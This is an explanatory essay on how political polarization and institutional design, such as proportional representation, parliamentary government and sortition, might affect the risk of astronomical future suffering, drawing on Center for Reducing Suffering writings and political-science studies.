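# How political polarization and institutional design affect the risk of future catastrophic suffering

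## The research questions and the terms they use

Political polarization is the growth of distance or dislike between political camps. Most research on it concerns elections, legislation and trust in government, but a few researchers suspect that a bitterly divided society is more likely to cause enormous suffering in the distant future, or to fail to stop it. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small think tank, keeps a public list of open research questions, some of which concern this suspicion and the political reforms that might follow from it.

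Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded CRS in 2020. Vinding, a mathematician by training, wrote *Reasoned Politics* (2022), which describes what politics would look like if reducing suffering were a core value. The book separates reflection on values from the study of which policies serve them. Vinding left CRS in 2026 to do independent research, according to Vinding's *About* page. Baumann, a former quantitative trader, wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), an introduction to the kind of catastrophe that CRS most wants to prevent.

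### S-risks

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of an outcome with suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far" (Baumann, 2017, *S-risk FAQ*). Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count today's factory farming as an s-risk, even though people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*), because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

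Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. For example, an advanced AI system might run vast numbers of simulations to predict what people will do, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer, though nobody wants them to. In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose. One side in an escalating war might threaten the worst outcome it can bring about, then carry out the threat when the other side refuses to yield. A natural s-risk involves no agent. Wild animals might live on many planets and starve, sicken and eat one another as they do on Earth. (If human settlers had brought the animals, Baumann would class the same suffering as incidental.) Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. Politics most obviously affects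 the other two kinds, because governments decide whether to restrain a profitable cruelty and whether to escalate a conflict.

*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) explains why remote possibilities like these might deserve attention now by comparing three futures: one free of severe suffering, one with about as much suffering as today, and one that is astronomically bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future like today contains 1 unit of suffering and the astronomically bad one contains 1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the future like today to the one free of severe suffering removes 0.01 units in expectation. Moving a hundredth of a percentage point from the astronomically bad future to the one like today removes about 0.1 units, which is ten times as much, even though the shift in probability is a hundred times smaller.

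The arithmetic depends on the figure of 1,000 and on someone being able to produce the shift. It is also persuasive only to people who already believe that the far future deserves great weight and that preventing severe suffering should come before, for example, adding more happy lives. Baumann accepts moderate versions of these premises and rejects the strong ones. DiGiovanni responds to doubts about whether anyone can influence the far future by appealing to lock-in, in which a state of society, including its values or power structure, becomes permanent or nearly so. If a cruel regime could lock itself in within a few decades, preventing it requires foresight about those decades, not about the next million years.

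Outsiders have doubts about the probabilities. In its profile *S-risks*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem, and guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. CRS replies in *Non-Negligible* that astronomical suffering could arise by many independent routes, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any one. That is true, but it doesn't show that the total risk is large unless we have numbers for the routes. Ten routes with a chance of one in a billion each add up to only one in a hundred million. CRS's more persuasive point is that the mechanisms are familiar, since tyrants and indifferent industries have caused mass suffering before, with weaker technology and fewer victims within reach.

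Someone who accepts the focus on worst cases need not work on a single scenario. Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios*, notes that deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for much of the total, and that future suffering may be similar. But a heavy tail can still contain many different things. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word counts. In a standard collection of American English text, 135 words make up half of everything written. These words are a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, but 135 separate targets would still be a broad focus. If the worst futures are that varied, and nobody knows which of them to fear most, then measures that help across many of them look attractive. Baumann gives improving the political system as an example.

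### What CRS asks about politics

Under the heading "Better politics", CRS reasons from that same uncertainty that society should be in a good position to deal with problems nobody can foresee. It asks whether anyone can identify changes to political institutions that would clearly improve on what exists. It also asks whether efforts to improve politics are cost-effective for someone concerned with the long term, and with s-risks in particular, or whether the area is "too intractable, risky, and crowded". Its other questions are whether voting reform deserves high priority and how political decisions can take more account of all sentient beings, most of whom will never vote.

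CRS writes that too much polarization makes consensus or fair compromise harder, undermines trust in public institutions, and tends to worsen conflict. It asks how political decisions could centre more often on aims that nearly everyone shares, and how to reduce polarization robustly and lastingly "without the risk of backfiring in unexpected ways". It also asks whether any of four existing proposals (voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting) is tractable and effective.

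Under "Reducing malevolence", CRS asks two more questions about institutions. The first is which political norms, institutions and systems are "least likely to result in malevolent leaders", which in this literature means rulers with strong traits of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism or sadism. The second is whether sortition, the choice of political decision-makers by lot instead of by election, might reduce such people's influence. Presumably it could help because people who crave power couldn't improve their chances of being chosen by campaigning.

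All these questions were still on the list in December 2026, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* still refers readers to it. But the organization's own work has shifted toward AI and space. In blog posts published around its *Essay contest* on space expansion, CRS said a newer list, "Open Questions on AI and Space", covers the areas it expects to be especially important in its near-term work. It has about three full-time staff and is raising $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. With so few staff, this choice doesn't imply that CRS considers the political questions unimportant, but it leaves them to other researchers.

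In the cost-effectiveness question, "crowded" refers to how many people already work on a problem. Hardly anyone works on s-risks, which suggests that good opportunities remain. DiGiovanni points out that this reasoning is weaker for polarization, because many people who have never heard of s-risks already try to reduce polarization in order to improve government. A newcomer's work therefore has to add something to theirs.

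### Polarization of views and polarization of feelings

CRS writes of "polarisation and tribalism" without distinguishing the different meanings of those terms. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* reports that two-thirds of studies of political polarization also fail to define it. The most important distinction is between ideological polarization, which is growing distance between political groups in what they believe or want, and affective polarization, which is growing dislike and distrust between them, however far apart they are on policy.

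In an invented country, half the voters support a Farmers' Party and half a Harbour Party. They disagree only about income tax: Farmers' voters want a rate of about 30 percent, and Harbour voters want about 40. Twenty years later, both groups still want the same rates. But they used to regard each other as neighbours with odd ideas about tax, and now they regard each other as liars and would be upset if a son or daughter married someone from the other group. Affective polarization has risen a great deal, while ideological polarization has stayed the same.

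Researchers usually measure this with a survey question called a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 (most negative) to 100 (most positive), and researchers subtract the rating of the rival party from the rating of the respondent's own. Suppose our voters at first gave their own party 70 and the other 50, and twenty years later gave them 70 and 20. Their score would have risen from 20 to 50. It would also have risen to 50 if they had come to rate their own party 100 and still rated the other 50. Researchers therefore have to look at the two ratings separately to tell whether dislike of the other party has grown.

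Researchers also use trait ratings, in which people judge how well words like "honest" or "selfish" fit each side. *Effects of an 8-Week Mindfulness Course on Affective Polarization* used both the thermometer and trait ratings on the two camps in Britain's referendum on the European Union, which shows that the camps need not be parties. Social-distance questions are about closer contact, such as how troubled a respondent would be if a relative married a supporter of the other party. *Affective polarization in a word* traces these questions to work by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes in 2012.

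With more than two parties, the subtraction needs a rule for combining rivals. Reiljan's 2020 Affective Polarization Index weights each rival by its share of the vote. For example, if supporters of a party with half the vote rate it 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, a rival with 40 percent of the vote 2, and a rival with 10 percent 6, the gaps are 6 and 2. Their simple average is 4, but the weighted average is 5.2 because the rival rated 2 is four times as large as the other. The index then averages these scores across all parties, again weighting by vote share. It covers only people who name a party of their own. Wagner's alternative, which *How warm are political interactions?* adopts, also includes people who don't, because it treats whichever party a respondent rates most warmly as the respondent's own.

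Polarization among politicians is separate from polarization among voters. Suppose the invented country's voters stay at 30 and 40 percent while their representatives in parliament drift to 20 and 50. Only the politicians have polarized ideologically, and a reform that restrains them may not change how voters feel about each other. Survey questions can obscure this distinction. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* based its score on ratings of six named politicians, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Such a score measures how voters feel about leaders, but not how they feel about the ordinary people who vote for those leaders or how politicians feel about one another.

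All of this differs from ordinary disagreement. The Farmers' and Harbour voters already disagreed when they still got on well enough. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* uses "ideological polarization" to mean that opinion clusters around two distinct positions. Voters whose preferred tax rates were spread evenly between 20 and 50 percent would disagree at least as much without forming two camps. Dislike is also distinct from violent conflict, since it is an attitude rather than an act. Voters who rate each other at 20 degrees may go on holding elections and handing over power for decades, and a country whose citizens like each other may invade its neighbour.

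In real electorates, views and feelings may well move together, and *Resentment Is Like Drinking Poison?* describes an active debate about how far disagreement over policy drives the dislike. The invented country shows only that they don't have to move together. That possibility matters for CRS's questions because a wide gap in what parties want could block compromise without any hatred, while hatred could destroy trust between parties that want nearly the same things, and a remedy for one problem may not change the other.

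### Risk factors and the chain of causes

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a 2019 essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann borrows the idea of a risk factor from medicine. Smoking is not a disease, and many smokers never get lung cancer, but a doctor can sensibly advise all smokers to stop without knowing which of them will develop which illness. Similarly, a risk factor for s-risks is a condition that makes an s-risk more likely or more severe without being one itself. Baumann names four, including polarization, and guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other respects can partly make up for a single failing.

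The comparison with smoking is helpful, but it makes the case about s-risks look stronger than it is. Doctors know about the dangers of smoking because they followed smokers and non-smokers and counted the deaths. Nobody can count s-risks across polarized and unpolarized worlds, so claims about what raises them must rest on argument and on evidence about things we can observe, such as wars and dictatorships. For this reason, Vinding judges policies by proxies, which are factors that are easier to assess than future suffering itself.

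CRS's questions about polarization presuppose a chain of causes. Institutions such as the voting system affect how polarized a country becomes. Polarization affects how much severe conflict there is and what sort of person rules, both of which affect the likelihood of s-risks. Institutions might also directly affect who rules, by keeping malevolent people out of office however polarized the country is.

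Effects shrink along such a chain. Suppose that a reform removed a tenth of a country's polarization, and that polarization accounted for a tenth of its risk of severe conflict. If the effects are proportional, the reform removes about one percent of that risk, and less than one percent of the s-risk. That could still matter a lot if the stakes are as large as Baumann thinks. But the evidence also gets weaker along the chain. Researchers can compare countries to study how institutions affect polarization, but they have only historical analogies, and no actual cases, for studying how conflict affects s-risks.

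## Why polarization might raise the risk of catastrophic suffering

In the 2019 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann calls this risk factor "polarisation and divergence of values". Baumann worries about a future in which powerful actors have values with little in common, or directly opposed values, and don't understand one another's point of view. Baumann grants that divergence alone may be harmless, because people with very different values can tolerate each other, for example when they aren't certain their own moral views are right. In a 2022 revision, Baumann renamed the factor "conflict and hostility". The new name refers to ill will but not to distance between values, so it is closer to affective than to ideological polarization.

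Vinding argues that large conflicts cause a great deal of suffering directly and also hold back moral progress, because people fight each other with resources they could have used to reduce suffering. A conflict can therefore do harm even if nobody gets hurt in it.

The argument that emerges from these texts has four premises:

1. Hostile groups override each other's moral concerns and miss cheap compromises that would prevent suffering.
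2. Hostility can escalate into war, threats and deliberate harm.
3. Partisans excuse malevolent leaders on their own side.
4. Risk factors compound, so polarization does more damage where other things are also going wrong.

The last premise affects only how much polarization matters. Any one of the others would be enough to make it a risk factor.

### Missed compromises

Suppose in the invented country of the Farmers' and Harbour parties, better stunning of animals before slaughter would cost the meat industry one percent of its profits. The Harbour Party cares a lot about this. The Farmers' Party doesn't, but it wants a new railway. The parties could bargain and get both the railway and the stunning law, but if each regards any concession as a victory for the enemy, the country gets neither. Baumann thinks polarization would also block measures against s-risks that require only small sacrifices,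 whereas even weak concern for suffering "could go a long way" under a government that tries to accommodate everyone's values.

Vinding adds that concern for suffering could itself become partisan. Most people in every party lean at least slightly toward reducing suffering, but if one party adopts the cause as its own, supporters of the other may come to oppose it. Vinding therefore wants advocates to keep the cause non-partisan.

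One objection is that a united society can agree to ignore the victims. Supporters of rival parties eat the same factory-farmed meat, and neither animals nor artificial minds have a say in political negotiations. Baumann (2020) accepts much of this in a footnote to an essay on political reform, writing that a government that serves average values well may still do badly at reducing suffering if most people's values leave out most sentient beings. Baumann suggests this may be a reason to work on values instead of political efficiency.

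Compromise can protect an atrocity. In 1820 and 1850, American politicians kept the peace between North and South with bargains that left millions of people enslaved. Compromise therefore reduces the risk of catastrophic suffering only under certain conditions. Polarization does the most harm when some people care about the victims and the rest are merely indifferent. If nobody cares, better relations between the parties won't help the victims, and if one side profits hugely from the cruelty, it may demand too much in return for ending it.

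### War, threats and deliberate harm

Baumann also expects that hostile factions will escalate their conflicts and that some people will come to want to hurt others out of hatred or revenge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus co-wrote, describes how fanaticism undermines bargaining. War is destructive, so two rational opponents would usually both do better to settle. But fanatics regard their values as sacred and any concession as betrayal. They also overestimate their chances of winning, and some welcome the fight.

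The essay includes a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. Its strictest count covers only respondents who said that humans ought to build a hell of endless, extreme suffering for the wicked if there isn't one already, that unbearable pain for evil people should last "forever", and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answering a survey has no real consequences, and presumably few of these people would build a hell if they could. The questions were also about "evil people", not political opponents, so the results are relevant to polarization only to the extent that partisans come to see each other as evil. Still, it's alarming that the wish is so common, because a few people with the power to act on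 it would be enough to create an agential s-risk.

For evidence that division leads to violence, we can turn to research on civil war. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed an index of social polarization in 1994. It treats antagonism as the product of two things: how strongly people identify with their own group, and how alien they find the other group. The index adds this up over all pairs of groups:

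P = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ¹⁺ᵃ · nⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the groups' shares of the population, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The number a sets how much a group's size strengthens its members' sense of identity. With a = 0, the index is the average distance between two people picked at random. The higher a is, the more big groups count.

If a = 1 and the distance between any two groups is 1, each group in a country with two equal groups contributes 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125, so the index is 0.25. In a country with four equal groups, each contributes 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.047, and the index is 0.1875. The four-group country is more diverse, since two random people belong to different groups 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the two-group country. But it is less polarized, because no group is big enough to rival the rest of the country.

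Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, applied the a = 1 version to ethnic groups in 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They counted a country as being in conflict during a five-year period if fighting that involved the government killed at least 25 people in any of those years. With factors such as income, population, democracy and earlier conflict held constant, the probability of conflict was about 13 percent for countries at the 20th percentile of polarization and 29 percent for those at the 80th. For wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, the probabilities were under 3 percent and just under 10 percent.

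In a comparison of countries with about the same diversity, the more polarized countries tended to have more years of conflict, though there were exceptions. Near the less polarized end, the United States had none and the Dominican Republic had one. Near the more polarized end, Sri Lanka had 26 and Guatemala had 30, but Estonia had none.

These differences are large, but they don't show that hatred causes war. Esteban and colleagues measured the distance between groups by how distantly related their languages are, partly because past fighting makes groups feel further apart, so a measure based on attitudes would have mixed the effects of war with its causes. Their index therefore describes a country's ethnic make-up and doesn't measure hostility between its groups. It would be zero for two political parties whose supporters all spoke the same language, however much they loathed each other.

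In a companion article in *Science*, Esteban and colleagues conclude that people in ethnic conflicts are probably using ethnicity to win power or wealth rather than acting on ancient hatreds. They found that polarization matters more when groups fight over something the losers must live under, such as political power or an official religion, and less when the prize is something like oil revenue, which the winners divide among themselves. This suggests that lowering the stakes of winning may prevent more wars than improving how the groups feel about each other.

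Even a terrible civil war also falls far short of an s-risk. And peace between hostile groups wouldn't remove the danger. Baumann points out that if future civilizations are very far apart, or defence is much easier than attack, they may be unable to invade one another. Then nobody could stop a cruel regime from doing what it liked within its own territory.

### Malevolent leaders and loyal partisans

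Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that a ruler's personality matters as well as the system, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. They fear that malevolent people are more likely than others to seek power and to make threats once they have it. Such a ruler might use advanced technology to cause suffering for pleasure on an unprecedented scale, or to make the regime permanent.

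Polarization could help malevolent leaders because voters judge character through party loyalty. According to Althaus and Baumann, people are too quick to see their opponents as malevolent and too slow to notice misdeeds on their own side. In a bitterly divided country, each side calls the other's leader a monster so often that voters have trouble telling a true warning from a false one. Vinding gives the example of Richard Nixon, who resigned as US president partly because members of his own party eventually turned against him. In a more polarized age, more of them might have stood by him. Vinding's point is that party loyalty could decide whether a malevolent leader stays in office, not that Nixon was particularly malevolent.

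People also fail to recognize malevolence when party loyalty isn't involved. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep agreements. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent rulers worsen things like war and extremism "fairly weak". One problem is that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader whose rule ended in disaster.

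Political scientists have tested whether partisans tolerate candidates who break democratic rules. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) showed Americans pairs of invented candidates and asked which they would vote for. The candidates' parties and policies varied at random, and some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings they disliked. Only a small fraction of respondents put democratic principles ahead of party and policy. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were especially unwilling to punish an undemocratic candidate on their own side. A study by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also found that voters are especially inclined to forgive undemocratic behaviour when the candidate belongs to their favourite party.

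In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested whether changing people's dislike of the other party also changes their support for democratic norms. In one method, participants played a short game for money with a supporter of the other party, who treated them well or badly. This changed how they felt about that party's supporters, but the researchers found little sign that it changed participants' support for democratic norms.

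The two results are compatible. A voter who hates nobody may still back a rule-breaker because the other candidate would double their taxes. If that is the usual reason, the distance between the parties' policies endangers democracy more than animosity does. Baumann's older label, which mentions "divergence of values", would then fit this premise better than the newer one. However, a game lasting a few minutes can't reproduce resentment built up over twenty years, so the experiments may have missed slower effects of animosity.

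Comparisons between countries support the premise more strongly. *Political Polarization, Incumbents’ Personalist Ambitions, and Democratic Backsliding* (2026) reports that more polarized democracies tend to become less democratic, and that the effect is stronger when the leader in office wants to concentrate power in their own hands. Polarization also makes citizens more likely to endorse that kind of politics. This is close to what Althaus and Baumann feared, although the causation may partly run the other way, because ambitious leaders have good reason to stir up hostility.

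Kaftan and Bormann argue that very low ideological polarization between parties is also dangerous, particularly when there are few parties, because voters can't meaningfully choose between alternatives that look the same. They make this argument in an earlier draft of *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe* (2025), a study of the period in which many European democracies collapsed. If they are right, the aim should be a moderate distance between parties rather than the smallest possible one.

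*The Problem with Polarization Research in an Age of Extremism* raises a more basic objection. When one side accepts elections and civil rights and the other is trying to destroy them, the word "polarization" makes an attack sound like a mutual dispute. Calling for calm on both sides may then weaken the defenders. I find this persuasive as a warning about remedies, but polarization may still raise the risk, because a would-be tyrant benefits if supporters fear the other side too much to desert. The objection does show that a lower polarization score isn't good in itself, since the score would also fall if the defenders gave up.

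Finally, Baumann notes in a footnote to the 2020 essay that a dictatorship need not be an s-risk. He suggests that the danger may come mostly from extremist ideologies that make conflict worse, rather than from how much a government controls its citizens' lives. The essay on fanaticism attributes 60 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, and 69 percent to fanatical actors under any kind of regime. It attributes less than 3 percent to democracies.

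The figures depend on who counts as a fanatic. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian scholar brought up the massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement from the United States, which was presenting itself as the champion of liberal democracy. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be true, but if any sufficiently bad act by a liberal state counts as fanaticism, then fanaticism and atrocity are linked partly by definition.

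### How risk factors combine

Besides polarization, Baumann's 2019 list of risk factors includes advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, and weak security against people who want to do harm. The total risk depends on how these factors combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an s-risk is 1 percent with none of them present. One factor raises it to 3 percent whether it triples the chance or adds two percentage points. Two factors raise it to 9 percent if each triples the chance, but to only 5 percent if each adds two points.

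In the additive case, ending polarization always lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the multiplying case, it lowers the risk by two points if polarization is the only problem, but by six if law enforcement is also weak. In that case, reducing polarization would be most valuable in places that are already dangerous for other reasons.

Baumann thinks a society can partly make up for a single failing, which suggests that the risk factors multiply. For instance, a society with bitterly opposed values could still avoid the worst outcomes if it reliably enforced a ban on deliberately harming others. Those outcomes would then require several failures at once.

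This is plausible, but some of the factors may work against each other. A war that wrecked the world economy would delay the technology that makes astronomical suffering possible. Other factors overlap. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent rulers increase conflict and that conflict helps malevolent people gain power, so multiplying the two risks as if they were independent would count some of the same danger twice.

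### Voters now and powerful actors later

Almost all of this evidence concerns today's voters, parties and ethnic groups, while the argument is about whoever holds power when suffering on an astronomical scale becomes possible. Those future actors might be AI systems or a few governments, and we may learn little about how they will treat each other from how Americans feel about the other party in 2026.

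Althaus gives a reason to expect future actors' disputes to be harder to settle than ours. Many political arguments today are about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. In a very rich future, those questions might disappear and leave disagreements about ultimate values, where fanatics would see no room for compromise. This possibility makes future conflict more worrying, but it also makes today's data a poorer guide to that conflict, because the data come from disputes that are easier to settle.

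DiGiovanni's point about lock-in offers a better reply. If lock-in comes within a few decades, today's political systems will help determine who holds power at that time, and polarization matters if it is severe then. Severe polarization often subsides. Carnegie Endowment's *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022) identifies 105 episodes between 1900 and 2020 in which a country came down from extreme polarization for at least five years, roughly half of all episodes of extreme polarization. But a separate analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) finds that the United States is the only advanced Western democracy to have been so intensely polarized for so long. Since the United States is also one of the countries most likely to control powerful new technologies, its polarization probably matters more for s-risks than equally severe polarization in a small country.

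## Which political institutions might lower the risk

### How to judge an institution

Vinding judges political institutions with a two-step method. First, people work out what politics should aim for by stating their values, arguing for them and staying open to changing them. Then they ask, as a question of fact, which policies best serve those values. Someone who believes taxation is wrong in itself can answer this question quickly for taxes, but it is very hard to answer for someone who wants to reduce suffering.

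In Clearer Thinking's *How can we un-break politics?* (2022), a podcast interview with Vinding, host Spencer Greenberg doubts that argument can settle people's most basic values. He imagines two brilliant robots, one built to care only about making macaroni and the other only about making pizza, who could never persuade each other. Vinding replies that people have changed their minds about slavery and women's rights, and that most would say the change wasn't arbitrary. This dispute affects the ideal more than the recommendations, because peace, free speech and removable leaders appeal to people with very different values.

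Vinding pictures society in a landscape where each direction leads toward a different kind of catastrophe. Since we don't know exactly where the danger begins, a good policy moves society further from several catastrophes at once.

To tell whether a policy does so, Vinding uses three proxies:

- **Cooperation:** does the policy make compromise easier and conflict less likely?
- **Better values:** does it increase concern for all sentient beings, and keep cruel people out of power?
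- **Capacity to reduce suffering:** does it give people useful knowledge, tools and resources? Technologies that mainly make it easier to do harm count against a policy.

Vinding doesn't assign weights to the proxies, so the method gives no clear answer when a policy improves one and worsens another.

### Parliamentary government with proportional representation

Vinding's preferred reform combines a parliamentary system with proportional representation. In a parliamentary system, the legislature appoints the government and can dismiss it, whereas in a presidential system voters elect the head of government separately. Under proportional representation, parties win seats in rough proportion to their share of the vote. The main alternative is plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat.

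In this example, the country of the Farmers' and Harbour parties has a president and a 100-member parliament, all elected by plurality voting. A new Animal Party gets 10 percent of the vote, against 48 percent for the Farmers' Party and 42 percent for Harbour. If these shares are the same in every district, the Farmers' Party wins the presidency and all 100 seats. After the reform, the Farmers' Party would have 48 seats, Harbour 42 and the Animal Party 10, so the Farmers' Party would need a partner to govern.

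That need encourages parties to cooperate. The Farmers' Party might offer the Animal Party the slaughter law it wants. The Farmers' Party also has a reason not to insult Harbour, which could be its partner after the next election. Losing is also less frightening, because the losers keep their seats. Vinding cites evidence that parliamentary countries are more stable and have fewer coups, and that countries with proportional representation fight fewer wars.

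The effect on values is less certain. The Animal Party now has ten members who can argue its case in parliament, and Vinding reports that parliamentary countries protect press freedom better, which helps people change one another's minds. But a party that wanted to persecute a minority would also get ten seats with the same share of the vote.

The case for keeping cruel people out of power is stronger. Removing an American president through impeachment takes a majority in the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate, while a simple majority of parliament can usually remove a prime minister. Party loyalty may still protect a prime minister whose own party has a majority, but a Farmers' prime minister whose party held 48 seats would lose office as soon as the Animal Party changed sides. This is a good reason to want both reforms together.

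A president and a legislature controlled by different parties can block each other for years. In a parliamentary system, the government depends on parliament's support, so it can usually pass its laws. Vinding also cites lower corruption and better bureaucracies in these systems. However, a more capable government could also support factory farming more efficiently.

### How the proposals compare

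Vinding gives each proposal a score from −10 to 10 for how promising it would be to promote now. The scores, which Vinding calls rough and highly tentative, don't measure how good each institution would be if it already existed. Liberal democracy gets only a 6, although Vinding thinks the gap between democracy and autocracy may be larger than any gap between today's democracies and something better. One reason it doesn't score higher is that American foreign-policy institutions already spend more than $2 billion a year promoting it.

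| Proposal | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---:|---|
| Political representation of all sentient beings | 7 | Few people work on it, the public is fairly sympathetic, and countries can introduce it gradually |
| Voting reform and parliamentary government | 6 | The evidence is good and the United States has neither, but constitutions are hard to change and many people already work on voting reform |
| Advancing liberal democracy | 6 | The benefits are large and well supported, but the cause already gets a lot of money |
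| Research on algorithmic government, in which software makes more political decisions | 5 | It could reveal the worst ways such a system might fail |
| Sortition | 3 | It could make politics less of a contest, but no modern country has tried it as a full system of government |
| Prediction-market government, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies | 1 | Many people already promote prediction markets, and there is little reason to think they would govern better |
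| More direct democracy | 0 | The evidence is mixed |
| Rule by the knowledgeable, for example through extra votes for people who pass a test | −3 | People who fail the test may feel excluded, which could worsen polarization |
| Adopting algorithmic government now | −3 | Nobody knows yet which form, if any, would work |

The theoretical case for sortition is stronger than you would expect from its score. Vinding describes an assembly of perhaps 500 randomly chosen citizens who would make a country's laws for a few years, with good pay and time to study the issues. They would have no campaigns to run and no party to obey, so they could admit to changing their minds. Critics worry about their lack of expertise, and voters might miss the feeling of influence that elections give them. Vinding's score is low mainly because the advantages depend on replacing elected politicians, and parties would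 still compete for power if the assembly only gave advice.

Sortition would also keep malevolent people out less reliably than one might hope. In Vinding's example, people may decline to serve. Suppose that 1 percent of adults are malevolent and always accept, while only a tenth of everyone else does. Malevolent people would then make up about 9 percent of those who accept, or about 46 of the 500 members. Compulsory service would reduce that to about five. Even 46 members couldn't pass a law alone, but they might seek influential positions in the assembly.

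Two reforms for animals were still undecided when Vinding wrote the book. One was a British bill to set up a committee on animal sentience, which became law in 2022. The Animal Sentience Committee advises Parliament on how ministers' decisions take account of animal welfare, and ministers must respond to its reports within three months (UK government, 2025). The committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* explains that the law covers all vertebrates except humans, as well as some invertebrates, such as octopuses and crabs. The committee has even reported on the Online Safety Act and a bill about rented housing.

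The committee only gives advice, which ministers can reject, so it falls well short of the representatives Vinding has in mind, whose only job would be to speak for animals in the political process. But it gives animals a permanent place in government and supports Vinding's claim that countries can adopt this reform in small steps.

The other proposal was a Swiss initiative to ban factory farming, which about 63 percent of voters rejected in September 2022. Vinding had suggested that direct democracy might speed up moral progress by letting activists put such questions on the ballot. The initiative started a national debate, and more than a third of voters supported it. But Swiss men also used referendums to keep women from voting in national elections until 1971, so a score of zero for direct democracy seems fair.

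### Do these institutions cause the good results?

The best-supported finding is that democracies rarely fight one another. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Imai and Lo found that a hidden factor could explain away this pattern only if it were 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

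One possible cause is that people are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* found this in several countries, including Brazil and Germany, by repeating an earlier survey experiment.

But this finding is about pairs of democracies. Ginsburg (2013), in *War and Constitutional Design*, summarizes the wider research as showing that democracies are overall at most slightly less warlike than autocracies, though scholars dispute this. Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, say that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful, but that becoming a democracy is itself dangerous. This danger is a reason for caution about creating new democracies, but not about protecting existing ones.

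For evidence on which kind of democracy is best, Vinding relies on *Explaining wars fought by established democracies* (Leblang and Chan, 2003), which found that the electoral system was the most important institution for reducing involvement in war. Countries with proportional representation were significantly less involved in war on three different measures. However, there are so few established democracies to compare that it is hard to separate the effect of the voting system from the effects of power and geography. The United States and Britain, which have fought often, use plurality voting, but they are also major military powers. Israel has proportional representation and has fought many wars.

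In Ginsburg's more direct explanation, institutions could prevent wars by letting legislatures reject them. In 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the British Parliament to support military action against Syria, lost the vote 285 to 272, and gave up the plan. Using data on constitutions and military disputes, Ginsburg found that countries use force abroad less when the legislature has a role in the decision.

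That finding supports strong legislatures, but not necessarily parliamentary government. The American Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, and Ginsburg cites research showing that presidents use force less when the other party controls Congress. A prime minister normally has a majority in parliament, which makes it easier to pass laws but may also make it easier to go to war. A coalition might avoid this problem, because the smaller partner can refuse to support a war.

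The broader case for parliamentary government comes from Tiago Santos, a diplomat and political scientist. One fact Vinding takes from him is that every country in the top 20 of a United Nations inequality-adjusted development index is parliamentary. This is weak evidence, because many of those countries are in northern Europe and have long been rich and stable, and such countries may simply tend to have parliamentary systems.

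A reader of Santos's *The effective altruist case for parliamentarism* raised a similar objection about former British rule. Santos replied that studies usually control for a country's legal origins, and that some compare each country with itself over time, which cancels out anything permanent, such as who colonized it. This answers the point about Britain well but is less convincing about stability, because a country that changes its system of government is usually changing in other ways too. Santos accepts that this kind of problem may never go away completely.

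American cities provide limited evidence. Some elect a council that appoints a manager, as a parliament appoints a government, while others elect a powerful mayor separately. Vinding reports that cities with managers tend to have less corruption and less conflict among senior officials. There are thousands of cities to compare, and they share a national culture. But cities often choose their own system, so well-run cities may be more likely to choose managers. Cities also have no armies and can't abolish national elections, so this evidence is more relevant to competent administration than to stopping tyrants.

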